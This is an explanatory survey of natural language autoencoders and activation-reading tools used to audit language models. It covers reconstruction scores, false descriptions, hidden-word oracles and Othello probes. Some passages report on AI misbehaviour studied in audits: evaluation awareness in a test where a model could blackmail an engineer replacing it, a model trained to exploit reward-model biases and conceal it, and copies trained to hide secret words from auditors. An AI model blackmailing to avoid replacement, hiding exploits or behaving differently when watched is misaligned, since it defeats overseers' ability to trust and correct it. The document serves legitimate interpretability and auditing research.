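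### Variance explained

Researchers report the quality of an NLA's reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always produced the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose the two activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each is 0.5. If the reconstructions are (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), each has a squared error of 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08, so the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

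The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. Each NLA used activations from a single layer about two thirds of the way through the network. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors.

A score in this range doesn't require much insight into the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. A verbalizer could therefore score well by quoting the input. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes quote their input, although quotation doesn't dominate their descriptions.

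During training, the descriptions became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain. Some gains were small. On classification questions about the input, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent, so the verbalizer had already learned most of what it needed from the warm start.

### Why a false description can earn a high reward

The reconstruction loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "cheerful" for every sad poem and "sad" for every cheerful one. The reconstructor would learn to reverse the words, and the loss would be as low as with accurate descriptions. The warm start makes such a swap unlikely because the verbalizer starts with mostly sensible descriptions, but neither the warm start nor the penalty ensures that its statements are true.

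Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. A case number likewise identifies a court case without describing it. FVE isn't an independent check either because, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes, it measures the quantity that the NLA's training optimises.

This may also explain some ordinary mistakes. If a text is about Korean history, naming the wrong Korean king could still help the reconstructor by pointing it towards that topic. The loss would then favour the false name over no name.

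### The couplet experiment

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they could change a model's behaviour by editing an NLA's text. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit.

They then rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations, and the researchers added the scaled difference between them to the model's activation at the line break. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other lines were odd or incoherent.

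The edited text contained "mouse", so the added vector might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and the resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment apparently didn't replicate on the public version of the model.

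Neither experiment shows that the original description was accurate. The reconstructor produces the vector from two pieces of English text, so the vector could push the model towards "mouse" even if the verbalizer had been wrong about the rabbit. Šekrst and Geld similarly suggest that the model may respond to the vector in the number experiment as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. Earlier research that did not use an NLA also found rhyme planning in Claude Haiku 3.5, so the evidence that Claude models plan rhymes is stronger than the couplet experiment alone would provide.

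### Hidden codes and false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. If the NLA had encoded information in particular words or their order, these changes should have greatly reduced the FVE. They reduced it only slightly, and the effect didn't grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences reduced the FVE much more, but shortening also removes ordinary information.

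These tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. They couldn't detect the swap of "cheerful" and "sad", because a French translation would preserve it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reports that the reconstructor relied on some false statements in small NLAs trained on artificial data.

Claims about the input in an NLA's text are easier to check. In the couplet experiment, for example, the description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites as an invented detail. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and compare each claim with the original text.

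Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For example, an NLA might correctly describe a passage as about Korean historical records but wrongly add that it mentions a particular chronicle. Most false claims had at least some connection to the text. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although reconstruction kept improving.

Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared only once. But the repeated claims aren't independent evidence, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and the same verbalizer describes them all. If the verbalizer tends to wrongly mention kings when describing texts about Korean history, it may make that mistake at every token.

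Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the reconstructor could help separate true claims from false ones. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results for individual claims were too noisy to determine reliably whether a given claim was true.

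All these results concern claims that a reader can check against the input. An NLA may also produce text suggesting that the model plans to deceive or suspects it is being tested, which the input cannot confirm. The error rates for claims about the input may not apply to such statements. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

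### Changes to the recipe

Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B sometimes did better with activations from earlier layers. For six versions of the model that each hid a secret word, the NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. Their new verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers at once, plus a weighted combination of the layer 24 activations for earlier tokens, while the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. The extra layers improved results on the six secret words, and the earlier tokens helped the verbalizer identify the period when a piece of prose was written.

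Giving the verbalizer more input can also lead it to copy the text. When Bazzani and Mossing gave it separate activations for 12 consecutive tokens, its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA.

They also added a reward for factual accuracy. A language model judge compared each description with the text and its likely continuations, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. For a notice about a Korean language event that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the standard NLA wrongly named two other universities, while the NLA trained for accuracy described an "Academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university. When they instead trained normally for 500 steps and then used the reward for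 only 50 more, claims about the input became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. But the judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the reward does not directly train the verbalizer to make those claims true.

After the first 100 training steps, descriptions became less useful for identifying the period of a text or the method behind an answer to a math problem, even as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for rebuilding the activation may displace such information from the descriptions.

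NLAs can also describe activations that no input text produced. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", then did the same with thousands of other analogies. Across four models, 80 to 87 percent of the descriptions named the expected word, such as "queen", when the activations came from the words' own positions. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word. This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to directions in activation space as well as recovering input text. The researchers also used NLAs to describe the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. Extra reinforcement learning on such differences made the NLAs better at revealing secret words in models they hadn't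 been trained on.

Dingeto proposes training the target model so that its activations are easier to check. While the model learns to predict text, linear probes learn to read chosen information from one of its layers, and the model's weights adjust to help them:

total loss = next-token loss + *w* · probe loss

Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The activation should record whether each of 64 words had appeared recently in the text. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC of newly trained probes rose from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99, with no clear loss in the model's ability to predict text.

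An NLA trained on the modified model also became more accurate, but the improvement was smaller. Of the words it identified as being in the text, 44 percent were there, compared with 6 percent for an ordinary version of the model. A probe was also better at separating the NLA's true claims from its false ones, with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the special training. A user could therefore check the NLA's claims with a probe. This works only for information that someone chose before training the target model, but one of the main advantages of an NLA is that its descriptions can include things nobody thought to ask about.

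## Checking whether the sentences report the target model

When an NLA's description mentions something nobody asked about, the user has to work out where it came from. The target model's activation may have encoded it. But an activation also carries much of the input text, and the verbalizer is a language model that can draw on its own training. It can therefore write a plausible sentence that doesn't show how the target model processed the input. Evaluators have several checks for this, and the easiest is to remove the activations.

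### The same questions without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran this check on Patchscopes and on a verbalizer they trained with Pan and colleagues' LatentQA method. They looked for privileged information, which someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

In each trial, the target model processed a text about a subject, such as the United States. The verbalizer then used the resulting activations to answer a question, such as what the country's currency is. For the text-only baseline, the same language model received the text and the question but no activations. The table gives the share of correct answers when the target model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

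| Question | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

With Ministral, another model of the same size, the baseline did best, averaging 0.68 against 0.61 for the trained verbalizer and 0.27 for Patchscopes. The scoring favoured Patchscopes because the researchers inserted each activation at every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted a success if any resulting answer was right.

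The trained verbalizer may have got only the country from the activations and supplied the currency itself, as with "France" and "Paris" in the Patchscopes example. A high score on these questions therefore shows only that the activations identify the subject, which is unsurprising. The trained verbalizer beat the baseline on the questions about athletes, but this may be partly because it gives shorter answers, since an answer counted only if the right word appeared within 20 tokens.

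Anthropic's tests of NLAs have the same limitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all five tests they used to track the NLAs' progress. They use the tests to compare NLAs with each other, which is reasonable, but the scores don't show that an NLA provides anything the input text doesn't.

A similar problem affects experiments in which models report on their own activations. In one, researchers labelled sentences according to where the model's activations for them fell along a direction, gave the model some labelled examples, and had it label new sentences. They took its success as evidence of introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a linear classifier could do as well or better using only the input word vectors, before any layer had processed them. When they used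 directions from probes trained on random labels, which are unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

### Rebuilding the text from the activations

The text-only baseline shows that a task can be done without activations, but not that the activations contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to do the task by recovering the text. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama 3 model, which received no activations.

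When the rebuilding model had the activations of every token, this two-step method averaged 0.64, the same as the trained verbalizer. With only one token's activation, the rebuilt texts were much less accurate, and the best version of the method averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But when Patchscopes was also limited to a single layer and a single attempt, its average dropped to about 0.1.

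This means that verbalizers score no higher on these questions than we would expect if they recovered the prompt and then answered it as any chatbot would, though it doesn't prove that they work this way.

### Whose knowledge is it?

To tell whether an answer comes from the target model's knowledge or the verbalizer's, an evaluator needs questions that the two models would answer differently. Using an unrelated model as the verbalizer might make such questions easier to find, but that model may read the target's activations poorly. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations, it scored 0.20 or less on every kind of question in the table.

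They had more success with invented people. They gave each person a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game, then trained the target model on biographies and interviews that contained them. The verbalizer had not learned these facts, so it could reliably answer questions about the people only by reading the target model's activations.

In the first version, the facts suited the names, as when someone with a typically Italian name comes from Italy. The trained verbalizer named the right country 72 percent of the time. But a model that was given only the question and had never learned the biographies was right 36 percent of the time, so the name alone was a useful clue. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new target model, the verbalizer's accuracy fell to 3 percent. Its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled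 ones the new model had learned. In a third version, where the countries, foods and other answers were also invented, Patchscopes and the trained verbalizer both scored zero on everything.

The verbalizers may be only part of the reason for the zeros, because the facts seem to have been hard to read from the target model's activations by any method. In a later version with at most ten possible answers to each question, a linear probe trained on those activations was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time.

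Li and colleagues got stronger evidence from the reverse experiment, in which they trained the verbalizer on the invented people and gave it activations from a target model that had not been trained on them. The verbalizer gave the answers from the biographies 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers probably matched by chance, since there were so few possible answers. But the invented foods and countries were not in the target model's training data, so the verbalizer must have supplied them.

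The activation oracles of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues did better than untrained copies on similar questions, so better training may help. An evaluator can therefore use invented facts to measure how much a particular verbalizer gets from the target model, instead of assuming every verbalizer fails.

### Planting a word and looking for it

Evaluators can also plant a fact to test whether a verbalizer misses things. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) made copies of the language model Qwen3-8B and trained each one to hint at a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") without stating it. They trained one activation oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the altered copies, then asked the oracles to name the hidden words.

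The oracle trained on the copy that hides "leaf" was the worst at finding "leaf" in that copy, although we might expect it to be the best.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word (%) | Named the word or a close associate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94 | 99 |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71 | 86 |
| The copy hiding the same word | 35 | 51 |

These results are for copies trained only to play the hinting game. Every oracle did worse on copies that had learned to refuse requests for the word, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

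Each oracle failed mostly on the word hidden by the copy it was trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva trained another copy to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on the "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the oracle trained on the "moon" copy did the reverse.

When a copy was giving hints, a linear probe on one of the oracle's late layers could still identify the hidden word about 93 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But when the researchers applied the "leaf" oracle's own output layer to its activations at the same layer, the median rank of "leaf" was 8,788, compared with 3 in the oracle trained on the original model. Removing the effects of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the missing word.

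The 93 percent figure calls for some caution. Bersia and Gaintseva warn that their probes on the copies' activations may recognise the copy instead of the word, because activations from each copy appear in both the training and the test data. Those probes were more than 98 percent accurate even when the copies were doing arithmetic. The probe inside the oracle could have the same problem. The oracle trained on the original model provides better evidence, because it could name the word from the same copies' activations.

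One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word "leaf", because traces of it were present throughout training but didn't help the oracle answer the training questions. Someone auditing a suspicious model might naturally train an oracle on that model's own activations, but this could teach the oracle to ignore the concept the auditor is looking for. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

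A successful result still needs the text-only check, because an oracle could guess the word from a good hint. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore included a condition in which the copy always replied with a neutral phrase, such as "I understand". The oracle trained on the original model still often recovered the word from the copies that had learned to give hints, so it wasn't relying only on the hints.

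### Varying a state that nobody can observe

Auditors often want to know about states that nobody deliberately put in a model. One is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only during tests would make the results misleading, and its written reasoning might never mention that it suspects a test.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that the engineer about to replace it is having an affair, and the testers check whether it blackmails the engineer. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't, and in one transcript its reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a test. But the NLA's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

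Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't compare such descriptions with the model's actual belief, so they changed things that should make the belief stronger or weaker and checked whether the descriptions changed too. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of the model's response. A language model then graded the descriptions, and the transcript counted as "aware" if at least one mentioned a test.

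The first check compared tests with real use. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted as showing awareness of a test, and in seven of those evaluations the model never mentioned a test in its output. Among 50 real transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool, two counted, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was also low for real conversations with harmful requests, so the NLA wasn't simply responding to harmful subject matter.

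The second manipulation was steering. The researchers made a vector by comparing activations for two similar prompts, one with a statement that the model was being tested and one without. Adding the vector increased the number of aware transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced the number.

For the third, they had Claude rewrite test questions to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of aware transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

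The percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 descriptions would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. With 200 descriptions, it would be about 18 percent for the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

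The NLA can also miss test awareness that is plain from the output. In the blackmail evaluation, the model mentioned a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged, partly because the 50 tokens covered only a small part of a long response. But even the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to these remarks didn't mention a test.

### A suspicion or a format

Šekrst and Geld object that these manipulations don't show what the state represents. If an activation encoded only that a prompt looks artificial or has the format of a benchmark, it would still be more active in tests than in real use, and rewriting the prompts to sound natural would make it less active. Steering might affect it in the same way. The experiments show that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they don't show that this state is a suspicion, as the verbalizer describes it.

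Some of the descriptions that counted as aware strengthen this objection. One, for a programming benchmark, included the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without inferring why it has received the question. The steering result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The NLA may have been describing what they had added.

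A test by Singh and colleagues suggests how to separate such explanations. Earlier research had found that Claude models could sometimes detect when experimenters added a concept's vector to their activations. That experiment included only normal and altered trials, so a model that detected just an unusual state would give the same answers as one that detected the alteration. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards the concept. In these trials too, four open models often reported that someone had altered their activations, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases.

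Evaluation awareness needs a similar third condition. Researchers could give the model real users' requests that happen to look like exam questions, along with tests built from ordinary requests. If the NLA mentioned testing only for the exam-like requests, it would probably be responding to their format. The rewritten prompts can't settle this because rewriting made them both less like exam questions and less suspicious.

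### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's objection to the evaluation awareness results is part of a broader argument about what an NLA's training rewards. They imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the activation is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. In that case, removing the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not make the reconstruction worse.

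A description can also be true without helping to explain the model's answer. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps to explain how a model gets from a question about Dallas to the answer "Austin". The two descriptions would get the same score from a reconstructor that recovered only "Texas" from each.

Deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but that is not evidence against this argument, because all those claims were about the input text rather than what the activation does.

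Šekrst and Geld suggest a test for each explanatory claim. The researcher edits the claim and runs both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the reconstruction score isn't evidence for the claim. If it does change, the researcher adds the difference to the target model's activation and checks whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. They also recommend listing explanations separately from words that only identify the activation, and marking untested explanations as hypotheses.

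This test would rule out many empty claims, but passing it isn't proof because the added vector comes from text that the researcher wrote, as in the couplet experiment. A stronger test would require predicting behaviour that the researcher hasn't already written into the edit.

### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether activation-reading tools help with such predictions. They began with odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. For example, when asked to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min", Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names had misled it, since it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

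They automated this process, using Claude to find unexpected behaviour, propose causes and test them by editing the prompt. This produced 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular prompt edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed the rate by no more than 15. The false claims were also plausible, because Claude had selected them for testing.

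A second language model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always had the transcript, and in some runs it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The table gives the AUC for separating true claims from false ones.

| Model making the predictions | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
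| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the target model and when the researchers allowed more tool calls or more tokens per call.

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. NLA descriptions changed Opus 4.8's answer on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, mostly to predicting that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true ones.

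One of the NLA's failures shows how a reasonable description can mislead. Gemma had to look up the goals of a streamer on the video site Twitch. The user hadn't named a streamer, so Gemma chose "xqc", a name it copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and "xqc" is one. The predictor concluded that the default setting didn't matter, but changing it stopped Gemma from choosing "xqc".

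The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but they almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues were more common, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUC by just 0.001.

Supporters of NLAs might reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses rather than decide between them. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model switched languages. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

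Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an NLA was needed to find this hypothesis. They gave two older Claude models a description of the behaviour and asked them to list five possible causes. The faulty data was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by one model and in six of ten by the other. For three other puzzles from the same research, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 80 percent of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have helped the models guess correctly. Even so, an evaluator should compare an NLA's suggestions with those of a model that isn't given the target model's activations.

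### Why audits of altered models go better

NLAs have done well in another kind of test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had altered. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper that described 52 biases in reward models (the models that score answers during training). One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

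Agents that could use an NLA discovered this motive even without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and found text describing the habit as a known reward model bias. SAEs didn't help. They had features for separate habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

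The NLA's advantage had limits. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they found the invented paper almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. It also didn't help them find significantly more of the individual habits.

The NLA's verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights also contained information about the invented paper. It could have supplied that information itself, like the verbalizers in the experiment with invented people. The source hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it does matter for a claim about what one activation encodes. Giving the same NLA activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 would help show whether the information came from the activations or the verbalizer.

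Karvonen and colleagues explain why the tools help in these audits but not with ordinary behaviour. Training a model to have a narrow quirk tends to leave unusual content in its activations, such as a secret word or a reference to reward models, that appears nowhere in the prompt. An auditor can succeed just by looking for whatever doesn't belong. In the randomNum case, the names "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, so any description of the activations should mention them, but the auditor still doesn't know that they caused the mistake.

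Bazzani and Mossing report a gain on an ordinary model, which seems to contradict this. They had Qwen3-8B guess the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. It received either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random tokens in it. They tried 32 wordings of the request, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of them. Its activations evidently contained information about the writers that it didn't use well when it answered from the text.

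But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than either version of Qwen. Whether the NLA passes the text-only check therefore depends on the claim. It passes if the claim is that Qwen encodes more about a writer than its answers show, since Qwen is then the right comparison. But a claim that the NLA gives an auditor new information should be tested against the best reader the auditor has, and the NLA fails that test.

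These results are compatible because the tasks required different things from the verbalizer. A currency can be inferred from the text and common knowledge, so the activations add nothing. A planted secret is stored in the model and may not appear in the text, so the activations can provide information that a reader of the text lacks. A writer's native language is implicit in the text, and the activations help only a reader who would otherwise miss it. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what the model would have done with a different prompt, but an activation comes from only one prompt.

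Bazzani and Mossing found further signs of this last difficulty. In one test, an NLA's description had to show whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Scores stopped improving early in training, and better NLA designs didn't raise them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues consider another possibility, that activations do contain this information but current tools fail to extract it.

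Either way, the limitation affects the most important question about evaluation awareness, which is whether the model would have behaved differently if it hadn't suspected a test. An NLA may correctly detect the suspicion, but to learn whether it changed the model's behaviour, the auditor has to weaken it, by steering or by making the scenario more realistic, and observe whether the behaviour changes.

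## Checking whether the vocabulary imposed the concept

If weakening a model's apparent suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, an auditor still has to decide whether "suspicion" is the right word. People coined the word for human states of mind, and the state inside the model may cover a different range of cases.

Every method for reading activations limits the words available to describe them. For a probe or a concept activation vector, the experimenter picks the labels in advance. The logit lens can return only tokens in the model's vocabulary. A verbalizer's descriptions use the categories of its training text, which for an NLA includes the lists that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the warm start. If the network uses different categories, none of these methods can output them. The researcher may get a low score and conclude that the information is missing, or a high score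 and conclude that the label fits.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Research on a network that predicts moves in the game Othello shows how much the labels can matter. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a 64-square board. Each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between it and another disc of the player's own colour.

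Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only input was the sequence of squares played, so it never received the colours of the discs or the board position. Its top prediction was illegal 93 percent of the time before training and 0.01 percent after. Memorising games can't explain this, because a second network did almost as well (0.02 percent) after training on data that left out one of the four opening moves.

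Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square on the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27 percent error on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 percent. The researchers concluded that the network encodes the board, but not in a simple linear form.

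In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same network but changed the probe labels to show whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) repeated the comparison with fewer training positions.

| Study | Labels | Probe | Best accuracy (%) |
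|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Hopkins and colleagues | black, white, empty | linear | 79.6 |
| Li, Hopkins and colleagues | black, white, empty | hidden layer | 98.3 |
| Nanda and colleagues | black, white, empty | linear | 75.0 |
| Nanda and colleagues | mine, yours, empty | linear | 99.6 |
| Garg | black, white, empty | linear | 74.5 |
| Garg | mine, yours, empty | linear | 98.6 |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently found the same pattern. The accuracy of its linear probe for "mine" and "yours" rose from 90.8 percent in the first layer to 99.5 percent in later ones. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence from larger language models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, that networks learn the board.

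Someone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other by multiplying. For one disc, let *m* be 1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then *m* × *t*, so it depends only on whether *m* and *t* match. If the activation encodes *m* and *t* along two directions, a linear probe can't read the colour, as in the earlier example with *a* and *b*. A hidden layer can do the multiplication, which is why the larger probes succeeded.

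Even the 75 percent accuracy is only slightly higher than a probe could reach without telling the two disc colours apart. About 46 percent of the squares in Garg's sample are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right on about 46 + 54/2 = 73 percent of squares.

A high score for "mine" and "yours" could also have a dull explanation, since a disc usually still belongs to whoever placed it. Garg therefore trained a classifier on who placed each disc and how long ago, leaving out the flips. It was 80 percent accurate for black and white and 81 percent for "mine" and "yours". Garg measures how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

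share of the gap = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 92 percent of the gap, so the network must be encoding the effect of flips. The linear probe for black and white scores below the baseline.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues were right that the network encodes the board, but their labels made the encoding look more complicated than it is. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can project their preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. The network encodes squared distance linearly and distance non-linearly, so which kind of encoding a researcher reports depends on which quantity they prefer. In hindsight, relative labels such as "mine" suit Othello because the rules are the same for both players. But "mine" is still a loose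 description, since the network has no side in the game and predicts both players' moves.

### What editing the network can decide

Both teams also edited the network's activations to change one disc. They then counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed on the altered board. Without an edit, the network averaged 2.72 errors. Edits based on the non-linear probe for black and white reduced this to 0.12, and adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" reduced it to 0.10.

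This near tie is not very surprising. On any single move, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse, depending on whose turn it is, so an edit can succeed under either set of labels.

The teams' editing methods are more informative. Li, Hopkins and colleagues recalculated the edit for each activation, so it could push in opposite directions on Black's and White's turns. Nanda and colleagues used the same vectors regardless of whose turn it was. A fixed vector that meant "black" would produce the wrong legal moves whenever the players' roles reversed. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that collect information from only one player's moves, switching players each turn, as we would expect if the network tracks "mine" and "yours".

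These labels don't explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that in these cases the network may use simpler cues, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by discs of the player about to move.

The opposite problem is that a probe may easily read a human set of categories even though the network's output doesn't depend on them. For *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) made pictures in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and clean or fuzzy edges. Linear probes could read these parts from image networks, even in classes absent from the probes' training data, and removing one part from a network's representation left the others readable.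 But removing a part didn't change the predicted class as it should have if the prediction relied on that part. Because they removed only one linear direction each time, Lovering and Pavlick leave open whether the networks or their method caused this failure.

### Quine's rabbit

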